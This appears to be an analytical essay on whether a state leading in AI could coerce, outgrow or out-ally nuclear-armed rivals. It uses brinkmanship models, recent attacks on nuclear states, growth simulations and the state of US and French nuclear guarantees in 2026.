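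| Space resources | Earlier arrival, with more rockets and robots | Interference with warning or communications satellites |
| Spheres of influence | Better weapons, aid and investment to offer the rival's neighbours | Hostile bases or alliances near the rival's border |
| Disputed islands | Quick seizure with few casualties | Inhabited territory, or land the regime has sworn to hold |
| Limits on the rival's AI | Better monitoring, more effective sabotage and more to offer in exchange | Limits that would leave the rival permanently weaker |
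| Disarmament | Better inspection, but also more reason for the rival to keep its weapons | Almost immediately |
| Change of regime | Propaganda, spying and support for opponents | Immediately, and at the highest risk of war |

The categories are broad, and a demand's details can matter more than its category. Acton and Panda (2026) point out in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* that Russia's nuclear weapons did not stop Ukraine from leaving its sphere of influence, but the weapons probably made Washington more reluctant to let Ukraine join NATO. Taiwan is technically a disputed island, but Beijing may see its loss as a threat to the regime, so it belongs much nearer the bottom of the table than an uninhabited reef.

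Limits on AI are the hardest demands to classify as lesser or vital stakes. A cap on chip imports looks like a trade dispute if AI is one industry among many, but it is close to a demand for disarmament if both governments expect AI to determine which of them is secure in ten years. That expectation would give the leader its strongest reason to demand the cap and the rival its strongest reason to refuse.

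### Recent attacks on nuclear-armed states

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones that its agents had hidden in cargo trucks. Ukraine said it had destroyed at least ten bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, judged it most credible that 12 to 14 strategic bombers, or up to 15 percent of the fleet, were out of service at least temporarily. They included at least seven Tu-95MS bombers. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* cites an uncertain estimate that Russia had about 52 Tu-95MS bombers before the attack.

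Russia said in 2024 that an attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, but it responded to Ukraine's attack on them with 400 drones and 40 missiles against Kyiv. Ukraine has kept attacking since. In November 2026, Ukraine said it had hit five aircraft at a base about 420 miles inside Russia. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) reports that the month's strikes affected around 60 percent of Russia's oil refining capacity.

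Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary-general of NATO, cites such cases in her *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) to argue that the threat of nuclear retaliation is losing its power to deter. Her other main example is Israel. Iran targeted Israel's plutonium-producing reactor at Dimona in March 2026, during the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, and Israel did not even hint at nuclear weapons in its official comments.

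These cases show that a nuclear state will absorb serious conventional damage without using its weapons, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI leader could coerce one. Ukraine and Iran were already under attack, so brinkmanship theory predicts that they would run great risks, whereas an AI leader pressing for concessions would usually have less at stake than its rival. Ukraine's strikes also haven't made Russia give up the war.

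The attacker's identity also matters. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that attacks like Ukraine's will not provoke a nuclear response in a local conventional war, because Russia's nuclear doctrine is aimed at the United States. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to use after an attack on bombers. If American drones had hit the same bases, Moscow would have had to consider whether a missile attack would follow. Gottemoeller notes that Russia and NATO have carefully avoided fighting each other directly.

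The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, their most serious conflict since 1999, is a closer parallel because both have nuclear weapons. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan and struck targets there. The two sides exchanged air, missile and drone attacks for four days, then accepted a ceasefire that the United States helped to broker. India showed that it could strike deep inside a nuclear-armed country, but it took no territory and Pakistan announced no change of policy towards militant groups.

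Sanctions have done little better. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, but Russia was still fighting in late 2026. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006 and has kept building warheads. Acton and Panda write that North Korea used its nuclear programme as leverage in more than twenty years of stop-start negotiations and sometimes won concessions, such as energy aid, but never a broader political settlement. Sanctions may still have made both countries poorer and slowed their weapons programmes, which a state with an AI lead might consider worthwhile even if neither gave in.

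### Subnuclear superweapons

AI might produce weapons much more powerful than drones in trucks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact. Its examples of subnuclear superweapons are a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, and next-generation drones.

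Fearon's argument in Kreps and colleagues implies that AI-enabled weapons would give a country little leverage over a nuclear state. They might help it take marginal territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, but he sees nothing especially new in that. Nuclear states can already destroy each other's cities, so another way to hurt civilians adds little, and a target that cares enough about what is at stake can still raise the risk of nuclear war. Fearon also guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers still have to cross open ground to take territory.

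The cyberweapon that Hendrycks and colleagues describe shows the difficulty. If it destroyed a country's power, water and food distribution, millions could die and the government might fall. The harm would be comparable to that of a nuclear attack, even though the weapon was not nuclear. The latest US Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out what American nuclear weapons are for, says they should deter "high consequence, strategic-level attacks" as well as nuclear ones. Other nuclear states could also respond to such a cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

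Fearon's reply is weaker against limited use. A state with an AI lead could black out one port for a day and offer to stop, which would hurt the rival without threatening its regime. It might also destroy air defences around a disputed island before the rival could reinforce it. Fearon himself says that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, which is more than a marginal effect. In his example of Nagorno-Karabakh, the defenders had no nuclear weapons, so it doesn't show how much a nuclear state would tolerate.

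### Finding the rival's limit

The main objection to all these tactics is that the state leading in AI doesn't know how much its rival will tolerate before escalating. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says the decision to escalate can depend on perceptions of regime survival, domestic politics and even personal honour. A rival's leader might tolerate a great deal of harm, then overreact to a minor provocation.

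Domestic politics can raise the limit considerably. Powell's fuller formula, (w + s)/(w + d), includes s, the loss from submitting. If a reef is worth 5 to a government, but giving it up in public would add a loss of 50 in support, the government's limit rises from 0.5 percent to about 5.5 percent. An AI leader could reduce s by making its demand privately or by letting the rival present the outcome as a fair trade, as Kennedy did for Khrushchev over Cuba, though a leak would then make the crisis worse.

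The defender can also manipulate s by calling a reef sacred territory, stationing troops there or hinting at nuclear preparations. On the last day of the May 2025 fighting, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, and the defence minister then denied that it had taken place. Whatever the intention, the announcement gave outside powers another reason to act quickly.

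Such signals lose value if the defender overuses them. Acton and Panda note that Ukraine kept trying to liberate the regions Russia had annexed, despite Putin's nuclear threats, and even seized land in Russia's Kursk region. But a defender that has declared false red lines may still have real ones. According to Gottemoeller, Putin evidently came close to using tactical nuclear weapons early in the war to stop a rout of his troops, and China, India and his own generals helped dissuade him.

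Past success is also a poor guide to whether the next demand is safe. Suppose a leader plans ten demands and thinks the rival's limit is equally likely to lie at any of them. The first demand has a 10 percent chance of crossing it. If five pass safely, the limit must lie among the other five, so the sixth has a 20 percent chance. The risk still rises if the leader starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the rival has no limit within the ten. It is then 5 percent at the first demand and, after five successes, nearly 7 percent at the sixth.

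AI might help the leader estimate the rival's limit or persuade the rival's government to concede. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* tentatively expects AI persuasion to work well on unaided people, but much less well on leaders whose own AI advisers check what they are told. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute adds that faster technological change could make paths to escalation less predictable and technical leads harder to judge. In that case, the leader would know less about the rival's limit while making more demands.

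### Whether small losses add up to subjugation

A patient leader might hope to take everything through a series of small demands. Suppose the defender values its independence at 500 and the leader divides it into fifty demands, each worth 10 to the defender. The defender would run a 33 percent risk to keep all of its independence, but only about a 1 percent risk to resist any one demand.

But slicing also shrinks what the leader gains from each demand. If the leader values the whole prize at 10, as in the earlier example, each piece is worth 0.2, and the leader will risk only 0.02 percent for it. The defender is still about fifty times as resolute. The tactic therefore works only for pieces that the leader wants more than the defender does or can take before the defender reacts. The leader should run out of such pieces well before its demands reach the regime itself.

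The defender may also think that giving up the first piece creates a 10 percent chance of eventually losing the other 49. Holding on to the first piece is then worth 10 plus a tenth of 490, or 59, and the defender's limit rises from 1 percent to nearly 6 percent. If it puts the chance at 50 percent, its limit is about 20 percent. A leader known for making repeated demands would therefore meet resistance early.

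The risks to the leader accumulate as well. If each demand carried a 0.5 percent chance of nuclear war, fifty demands would carry a combined chance of 22 percent. A government that assessed each demand separately might never notice how much risk it was running.

The Soviet Union's collapse suggests that a nuclear state can lose almost everything without using its weapons. It gave up Eastern Europe in 1989 and broke apart in 1991 with tens of thousands of warheads intact. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* cites the cost of the arms race as one cause and suggests that Russia could be vulnerable to a similar decline if richer rivals outgrew it. But much of the collapse came from internal politics, and Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to hold Eastern Europe by force. The case shows that nuclear weapons can't save a state from political collapse, but not that a foreign government could cause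 one through a series of demands.

A rival that loses markets, allies and a few islands can still refuse the next demand as long as its missile submarines are safe. Concessions that weaken its ability to refuse are more dangerous. A limit on submarine patrols, foreign access to its command networks and a permanent cap on its military AI might each look tolerable, but together they could let the AI leader attempt a disarming strike that was previously too risky.

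## Outgrowing nuclear rivals instead of coercing them

An AI leader whose economy grew fast enough might not need to win any concessions from its nuclear rivals. It could leave them their territory, regimes and warheads and still end up with nearly everything else. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative, Tom Davidson argues that the leading country could come to produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone, and that this would be a route to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. He sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop it.

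### When a head start widens

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same, however high the rate is. For example, if two equally large economies both grow by 30 percent a year but one starts a year earlier, that one will then stay 1.3 times the size of the other.

Davidson expects AI to break this pattern because a country could turn its output into more labour. Today a rich country can build factories quickly but can't quickly add workers. If AI and robots did the work, factories could make the robots that build more factories, and growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration.

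A simple version of accelerating growth is

dY/dt = 0.3 Y^1.5

where Y is output, starting at 1, and t is time in years. The growth rate is 0.3√Y, so it begins at 30 percent a year and doubles each time output quadruples. The solution is Y = 1/(1 − 0.15t)².

| Year | Leader's output | Output of a follower one year behind | Ratio | Ratio under steady 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
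| 5 | 16 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 100 | 16 | 6.3 | 1.3 |

These parameters are only illustrative. The formula also gives infinite output after six years and eight months, so physical limits such as energy, materials and construction time would have to end the acceleration before then.

The leader's advantage depends heavily on where growth stops. If it stopped at 100 times the starting output, the leader would get there in year 6 and the follower in year 7, and they would be equal again. A one-year head start would then put the leader far ahead for only a short time, and any lasting advantage would depend on what it did in that year.

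### Why half of world output matters

Size can help as much as an early start. In Davidson's graphs, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. But countries that trade grow together, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

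Davidson thinks an AI lead could plausibly take the United States past half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. That figure makes sense if the ratio of American to foreign output rises eightfold, from one-to-three to eight-to-three, since a 25 percent share cannot itself grow eightfold. Britain started from a tiny share and never came near half of world output, so it is only a loose precedent. The United States and its allies would have an easier start as a bloc, because together they already produce more than half.

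The equation behind his graphs also shows how much growth it would take to get from a majority to 99 percent.

| Leader's starting share | Leader's growth by the time it reaches 99% | Everyone else's growth meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2,400-fold | 25-fold |
| 60% | 196-fold | 3-fold |
| 70% | 74-fold | 1.7-fold |

A bare majority is enough only if the physical limits are very far away. The last column matters for deterrence because it shows that the countries left behind keep getting richer. Their governments would find it hard to justify starting a war over falling behind while their citizens' incomes were rising.

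No country makes everything it needs, though. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output, so it could use the threat of ending trade to negotiate terms that preserved its lead. He thinks a gradual separation is more plausible.

The break could shrink the leader's output proportionally more than everyone else's, although equal losses are a convenient assumption. Suppose the leader has 60 percent of world output, and the break cuts its output to a third but everyone else's only to a half. Its share falls to 50 percent, and it is no longer outgrowing the rest of the world. Rivals that control a scarce input, as China does with rare earths, could cause losses of this kind.

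### How fast rivals can copy

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers can copy what the leader invents. For decades, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technology. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on American training methods, and OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance.

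American companies would also have strong reasons to spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so the companies would earn a lot by, for example, using AI to show German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots, and the next generation they built, would be in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to block profitable sales and accept a smaller American economy in exchange for a larger share of the world economy.

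Copying also has to get faster as growth accelerates. To hold the ratio at 1.3 in the accelerating example, a follower could be nine and a half months behind in year 1, but only about five weeks in year 6. Human engineers could hardly take apart an unfamiliar machine and build a factory for it in five weeks. Engineers with AI almost as good as the leader's might manage it, since they would have the finished product to study. Diffusion is therefore a much better defence for China than for a state with no strong AI of its own, unless China shares what it copies.

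Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks the most likely case is a group of American allies extending today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Members of the group might worry that a majority of them would later outgrow the rest in the same way, though a shared ideology could hold them together.

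In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) ran 4,000 simulations of two competing blocs to test whether diffusion or runaway growth would prevail. The leader began with an advantage in AI quality, deployment and hardware that lasted 3 to 24 months. Depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded, the blocs converged in 20 to 24 percent of runs, while the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent.

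These percentages are not forecasts, because Sytsma drew the parameters evenly from wide ranges. In five-eighths of the range for one parameter, a technology lead compounds faster than diffusion erodes it. About 78 percent of the runs in that part of the range reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. The model shows how much its results depend on this one assumption, but it can't establish whether the assumption is true.

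### Sunlight and other unclaimed resources

Davidson also argues that a country could take resources that nobody owns. He mentions the high seas and patents, but the largest resource is in space, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that used a temporary lead to capture most of the rest would stay ahead even after its rivals had matched its technology. This would solve the problem in the earlier example, where the follower caught up a year after growth stopped.

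However, space resources might only preserve a lead. If every country claimed them in proportion to its output, a leader with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of the solar system. To reach 99 percent, it would need a winner-takes-all advantage, which might arise if the first collectors in orbit could power the construction of the next. Davidson considers such an advantage plausible but leaves the question open.

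The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space, although the United States and several other countries let their companies own what they extract. A treaty might not restrain a country about to become permanently dominant. Rivals could do more to restrain it by launching their own missions early, since a modest presence would give them something to defend and a reason to be included in any division of space.

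### What a thousandfold advantage buys

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea and still can't make it do much that it doesn't want to do. Sytsma treats even a hundredfold gap as extreme, and says that economic dominance does not imply the ability to compel others by force.

China has supplied North Korea with fuel and food, so North Korea's survival doesn't show how a nuclear state would fare if the leading AI power had outgrown its patron too. Even then, isolation would work by making the state poor and perhaps unstable, and its missiles would be just as dangerous to a government that tried to dictate terms to it.

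Peaceful growth could also eventually threaten a rival's deterrent, because a much richer leader could afford sensors and a missile shield at prices that would ruin the rival. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected economic growth in the tens of percent a year and robot factories that could turn out thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. Growth wouldn't have to accelerate to open a large gap. If one country's economy grew by 30 percent a year and an equally large rival's by 3 percent, the first would be about ten times the size of the second after a decade.

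The leader could also outbid its rival for allies. A country that produced 99 percent of world output could nearly double everyone else's income by giving away 1 percent of its own. The rival's neighbours would have strong reasons to adopt the leader's technology, host its factories and vote with it. The rival's nuclear weapons would protect it from invasion, but they wouldn't give anyone a reason to borrow its money or buy its goods, so it could have almost no influence abroad.

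That outcome is less certain than it looks from the arithmetic. Russia is already far poorer than the United States, yet it started the largest war in Europe since 1945. A state with little to offer the world can still do it a lot of harm. The leader might do better to give such a state a share of the gains than to ignore it.

### Threatening war over peaceful growth

A rival that foresaw its decline might try to prevent it while it still could. But it would face the usual difficulties of compellence, such as saying how much growth was too much and by what date the leader had to slow down.

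Writing for IAPS, Delaney makes a similar point about AI projects. There is no definite moment when a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, and the leader can add computing power in small steps. He also gives the counterargument that vague threats can work. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian drone must do before a member shoots it down, but the possibility still discourages Russia. That is an example of deterrence, though, and vague threats probably work less well for compellence.

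The credibility of a nuclear threat also depends on what the rival expects to happen after the leader pulls ahead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) focus on the fear that the United States would use overwhelming power to threaten another country's survival. They note that a rival may doubt whether such power is technically possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether it would want to use it this way. If the rival gives each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the previous ones hold, it puts the chance of being overthrown at 12.5 percent.

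Suppose, in the brinkmanship formula, that the rival's survival is still worth 500 and the loss from nuclear war is still 1,000, and that the rival values its influence abroad at 50. If the leader's growth is certain to end that influence, the rival's stake in stopping the growth is 50 plus its expected loss from being overthrown.

| Rival's estimate of the chance of being overthrown | Its stake | Risk of nuclear war it will run |
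|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5% |
| 12.5% | 112.5 | 10% |
| 50% | 300 | 23% |

If the leader values its growth at 200, it will accept a risk of war of up to 17 percent. It can therefore ignore a rival that fears only irrelevance, but it may have to slow down for one that sees an even chance of being conquered. A rival's threat to start a nuclear war over growth alone is hard to believe, but it becomes more credible if the leader is also building a missile shield or talking about regime change.

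The leader could try to reassure its rival, but its own growth would make that harder. Patell and Guest point out that a financial penalty that looks enormous today could be trivial to a much richer country, and that a future government may not share the present one's intentions. One proposal, which Delaney also discusses, is to add a ban on helping to overthrow foreign governments to AI models' rules. Patell and Guest think credible restraint would be difficult if everyone were certain the United States would gain overwhelming power, but more feasible under realistic uncertainty. The promise of restraint might also need to last only until the rival expected to catch up.

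Sabotage doesn't require anyone to believe a threat. Besides attacks on data centres, Pimpale suggests disrupting the leader's supply chains or corrupting its AI training data, though these too would have to come early. Sytsma's simulations also suggest that sabotage has to come early. He tested a strong campaign against the leader's technology and hardware, which the follower began once the leader was five times richer. It prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases where technological leads were not self-reinforcing, but in only 12 percent of cases where they were.

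Even the 93 percent is probably generous, because the campaign resembles the chip controls that rich countries impose on poorer ones. A country with a fifth of the leader's income might have no comparable leverage over the leader. The poorer country's best opportunity would come while the gap was small, when its officials would have the least evidence that the risk was necessary.

### The Soviet collapse as a precedent

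People who think a rich country can defeat a nuclear rival without fighting often cite the Soviet Union. The Chronicles opinion article *The Computing Arms Race of Cold War 2.0* claims that the arms race Ronald Reagan began in the early 1980s nearly bankrupted the Soviet Union and brought down the Communist regime.

The economic explanation does not fit the timing of the Soviet collapse well. The Soviet economy had been smaller than the American one throughout the Cold War, and CIA estimates did not show Soviet military spending rising sharply in response to Reagan's build-up. Oil prices roughly halved in 1986, which hurt a government that depended on oil exports. Gorbachev's political reforms then let opponents organise and republics demand independence. Falling behind the West was probably one of his reasons for reforming, so relative decline did contribute, but through a choice another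 leader might not have made. North Korea went through a famine in the 1990s, made no such reforms and survived.

An AI leader therefore couldn't count on its rival to collapse when expected. China's leaders have studied the Soviet case closely, and many of them concluded that the party must never loosen its control. AI-assisted surveillance could help them maintain that control even if China's economy fell behind.

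Russia regained influence after the Soviet collapse. In 1999 it could not stop NATO from bombing Serbia, whose government it supported, but by 2022 it had recovered enough to invade Ukraine. A country that had fallen a hundredfold behind would find such a recovery much harder, but it could still keep its nuclear weapons, as Russia did through its weakest years.

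## Coercing states without nuclear weapons and protecting allies

Nuclear weapons let even a very poor state refuse some demands, but 184 of the UN's 193 members have none. The United States has promised to defend 32 of them, with nuclear weapons if necessary: Japan, South Korea, Australia and the 29 NATO members without arsenals. Russia has a similar arrangement with Belarus and a few other neighbours. Strategists call such a promise extended deterrence, and the state making it is the ally's patron. Most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear patron, so a state with an AI lead could threaten them with little risk of nuclear war.

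### What protects a state without a patron

Against a state without nuclear weapons, the AI leader mainly has to compare what it wants with what it would lose in a conventional war. If it values a concession at 10 and expects to lose 50 in a war, it won't fight. If AI cut the expected losses to 5, the concession would be worth fighting for. Cheaper conventional forces make much less difference against North Korea, because most of the expected losses there would come from nuclear retaliation.

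Occupying a country has often been harder than defeating its army. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003, but they stayed in Iraq until 2011 and lost nearly 4,500 troops. Automated surveillance and armed robots might make a hostile country much easier to hold, which would remove one of weak states' main protections. No government has yet tried to occupy a whole country this way.

Geography can also give a weaker state leverage, though few countries sit beside a strait as important as Hormuz, a major route for the world's oil. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, Iran in effect closed the strait. Trump then threatened to stop arming Ukraine unless European allies helped reopen it, according to an Al Jazeera report carried in Dominican Republic Post's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

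| Tool | Against a state with a nuclear patron | Against a state without one |
|---|---|---|
| Precise conventional force | May kill the patron's troops and start a wider war | Limited mainly by the cost of occupation and by what the target can disrupt |
| Cyberattack | Small attacks may bring no response from the patron, but a national blackout could | Little risk of serious retaliation |
| Denial of AI services and chips | A nuclear guarantee gives almost no protection | Works unless another supplier steps in |

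Because of the assurance dilemma, even a state with no patron might refuse to give in.

### Cutting off access to AI

No patron would plausibly threaten nuclear war over access to software, and the patron may itself be the supplier. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order applied even to the company's foreign staff, so it had to disable both models for everyone. The government cited national security, and Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

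The order made no exception for allies. Britain asked for one, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance", as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*. Two weeks later, the US government let Anthropic supply some trusted American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Ubergizmo's *US Lifts Export Restrictions On Anthropic Mythos And Fable Models* (2026) reports that Washington dropped the licence requirement in July.

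The order showed that the United States could withdraw a leading model from all its allies in one evening. It wasn't coercion, because Washington attached no demand to it. The cut-off also ended too soon to show what a long one would do, and Anthropic's older models remained available throughout. But a country that relied on a leading model to run its hospitals or defend its networks would be much easier to pressure. Denying chips works more slowly, because the target keeps the ones it already has.

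A cut-off also hurts the country that imposes it. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argues that the embargo treated allies as adversaries and encouraged them to build their own AI, which undermines Washington's plan to export American systems. This harm would matter less to an AI leader that no longer needed foreign customers.

### Berlin and the credibility of a patron

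A nuclear power's promise to defend an ally is hard to believe because keeping it could get the nuclear power's own cities destroyed. In 1961, Charles de Gaulle asked John Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. West Berlin was a harder case because it lay deep inside East Germany, and the roughly 12,000 Western troops there could not have held it. Nikita Khrushchev demanded that those troops leave in 1958 and again in 1961.

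The troops served as a tripwire, which made the American promise more believable because the United States would lose more by giving way. Powell's fuller formula for the risk of nuclear war a patron will accept is (w + s)/(w + d). Suppose the patron gains 20 by saving the ally (w) and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war (d). If it loses nothing more by giving way (s), it will accept a 2 percent risk. If it would lose 100 by giving way, because its soldiers had died and it had broken a public promise, it will accept a 12 percent risk. Khrushchev backed down over the troops, though the East German government built the Berlin Wall.

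The United States also put nuclear weapons in allied countries, about 7,000 in Europe by the early 1970s and up to about 950 in South Korea. It trained some NATO allies to deliver American bombs in wartime but kept control of the bombs. An invasion might have overrun the weapons, so stationing them near the front increased the chance that someone would use them. The United States removed its last weapons from South Korea in 1991 and now keeps only about 100 bombs in Europe.

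### Whether guarantees and deployed weapons deter

Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, tested these remedies with data on foreign nuclear deployments from 1950 to 2000. A patron can signal commitment through a public alliance, which would be embarrassing to break, or by deploying weapons abroad, which it pays for in advance. They found that states with a nuclear-armed ally were significantly less likely to be attacked, but stationing nuclear weapons on an ally's territory added no detectable protection. Fuhrmann (2014) concluded that the case for keeping American bombs in Europe was particularly weak.

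The second finding could be misleading if patrons send weapons to the allies in most danger. If those allies face twice the usual risk of attack and the weapons halve it, they would be attacked as often as other allies, and the weapons would look useless. Sorg's dissertation finds that the United States placed its weapons more to reassure allies than to deter their enemies, which makes this problem less likely.

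Guarantees look less reliable once a crisis has begun. In a 1984 study, Paul Huth and Bruce Russett examined 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which a state tried to deter an imminent attack on another. Deterrence succeeded in 31, or 57 percent. Nuclear weapons made little difference, and locally available forces mattered more. Like the studies of nuclear superiority, this one leaves out disputes that never became crises, so it probably understates the value of alliances.

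Russia's recent wars fit Fuhrmann and Sechser's first finding. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, but it has not invaded the Baltic states, which are in NATO and host no nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because Russia also cared more about Ukraine.

### How an AI lead changes a guarantee

An AI leader could make its own guarantees to allies more believable. If it could stop an invasion with drones and conventional missiles, it wouldn't need to threaten nuclear war, and the attacker would have to decide whether to escalate. Limiting the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war would also help. A patron that values an ally at 100 and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war will accept up to a 9 percent risk of that war to protect the ally. If missile defence cuts the loss to 200, the limit rises to 33 percent.

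The ally might not feel safer, though. A shield over American cities would not protect Seoul or Tokyo, and a rival that could no longer hit the United States might aim at them instead. The United States would also be more willing to start a crisis.

A patron that falls behind in AI has the opposite problem. In the table below, the AI leader wants something worth 20 to it. The lagging patron will run a 9 percent risk to protect its ally, but a 33 percent risk to ensure its own survival.

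| AI leader's loss from nuclear war | Risk the leader will run | Who holds out longer over the ally | Who holds out longer over the patron's own survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | Patron | Patron |
| 200 | 9% | Neither | Patron |
| 100 | 17% | AI leader | Patron |
| 40 | 33% | AI leader | Neither |

The patron's guarantee to its ally fails once the AI leader can cut its own loss below 200, but the patron's homeland is safe until that loss falls below 40. The patron would also be weaker in conventional forces, so it would have to threaten nuclear war earlier and over smaller things. If it expected only a few of its weapons to survive an attack, it would probably save them for its own defence. The leader could therefore break up a rival's alliances long before it could safely threaten the rival itself.

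### The guarantees in late 2026

Many American allies already doubt US protection for reasons that have little to do with AI. On August 16, 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to scale back "inappropriate and hostile" drills with South Korea, a day before a major exercise began (Hürriyet Daily News, *Asian allies stress 'critical cooperation' with US*). He also criticised Seoul for not helping to fight Iran (CNA, *Japan defence minister says US, South Korea cooperation 'critical' for security*, 2026).

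The United States officially maintains its nuclear guarantee to South Korea. The two governments set up the Nuclear Consultative Group in 2023 to make that guarantee more credible, and the group is due to meet for the seventh time in Washington on December 7 and 8, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on N.K. nuclear deterrence* (2026). Two senators, one from each party, have proposed a law reaffirming the guarantees to South Korea, Japan, Australia and NATO, according to The Korea Times' *Bipartisan US Senate bill reaffirms 'ironclad' nuclear deterrence pledge to S. Korea* (2026).

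South Koreans are also debating whether to ask for American nuclear weapons on their soil. Vipin Narang, a former Pentagon official, prefers nuclear cruise missiles on American submarines. Sohn and Lee (2026), in *The Goldilocks Fallacy*, object that South Korea, unlike some NATO allies, would then have no part in delivering the weapons. They worry that neither the United States nor South Korea alone can fully deter North Korea from using a small nuclear weapon first. Fuhrmann and Sechser's results support Narang's proposal, at least if the aim is to deter an attack rather than reassure the South Korean public.

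Japan also depends on the United States for protection, and its defence minister responded to the cut in drills by stressing cooperation with both Washington and Seoul. *In Seoul, a Search for Security Beyond Nuclear Deterrence* (Asagiri, 2026) describes a November meeting where Japanese and South Korean lawmakers discussed how to reduce nuclear dangers while relying on American weapons.

Taiwan has no such guarantee. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980. American law provides for arms sales to Taiwan but doesn't commit the United States to fight for it, and the senators' list of allies doesn't include it. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, which for now gives an American government a strong reason to defend it. That reason would weaken if the United States learned to make enough of these chips at home.

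France is offering its European allies a partial alternative to the American guarantee. In March 2026, Emmanuel Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence", under which allies join French nuclear exercises and can host nuclear-capable French jets. Finland's entry brought the number of partners to ten, according to RTL's *Dissuasion nucléaire avancée* (2026). A French Rafale had already visited a German air base near Cologne (Höller, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe*, 2026). In October, Rafales practised a nuclear strike with British Typhoons as escorts. EconoTimes' *France Expands Nuclear Deterrence Initiative to 10 European Partners* (2026) notes that France alone would still decide whether to use its weapons.

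De Gaulle's question therefore applies to France too, since Finns have to ask whether a French president would risk Paris for Helsinki. The policy may also change after the 2027 election, in which Macron cannot stand. *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz, 2026) asks whether it can survive French politics. Britain assigns its nuclear submarines to NATO's defence and announced in 2025 that it would buy 12 F-35A jets for NATO's nuclear mission. Those jets would carry American bombs, so they would offer little protection if the United States changed its mind about defending its allies.

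| | If the United States leads in AI | If China leads in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Better odds of defeating an invasion without nuclear threats | Most exposed, with no treaty and China close by |
| South Korea | Stronger guarantee, but Seoul stays within reach of North Korean missiles | More doubt that Washington would fight China on its behalf |
| Japan | Stronger guarantee, with American bases as likely targets | Pressure would probably begin over disputed islands |
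| Europe | Stronger protection from Russia, if Washington still wants to provide it | Main danger is Chinese AI in Russian hands |

None of these guarantees protects an ally from its own patron. Trump has threatened to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, an ally that the United States is supposed to defend. French jets might make such a threat slightly riskier, but they could not restore an ally's access to an AI model if the United States withdrew it.

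### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) considers what middle powers could do if the United States and China raced to build superintelligence. One option, which it calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins. For this to work, the patron would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a devastating war, and then respect its allies' independence even though they could not force it to.

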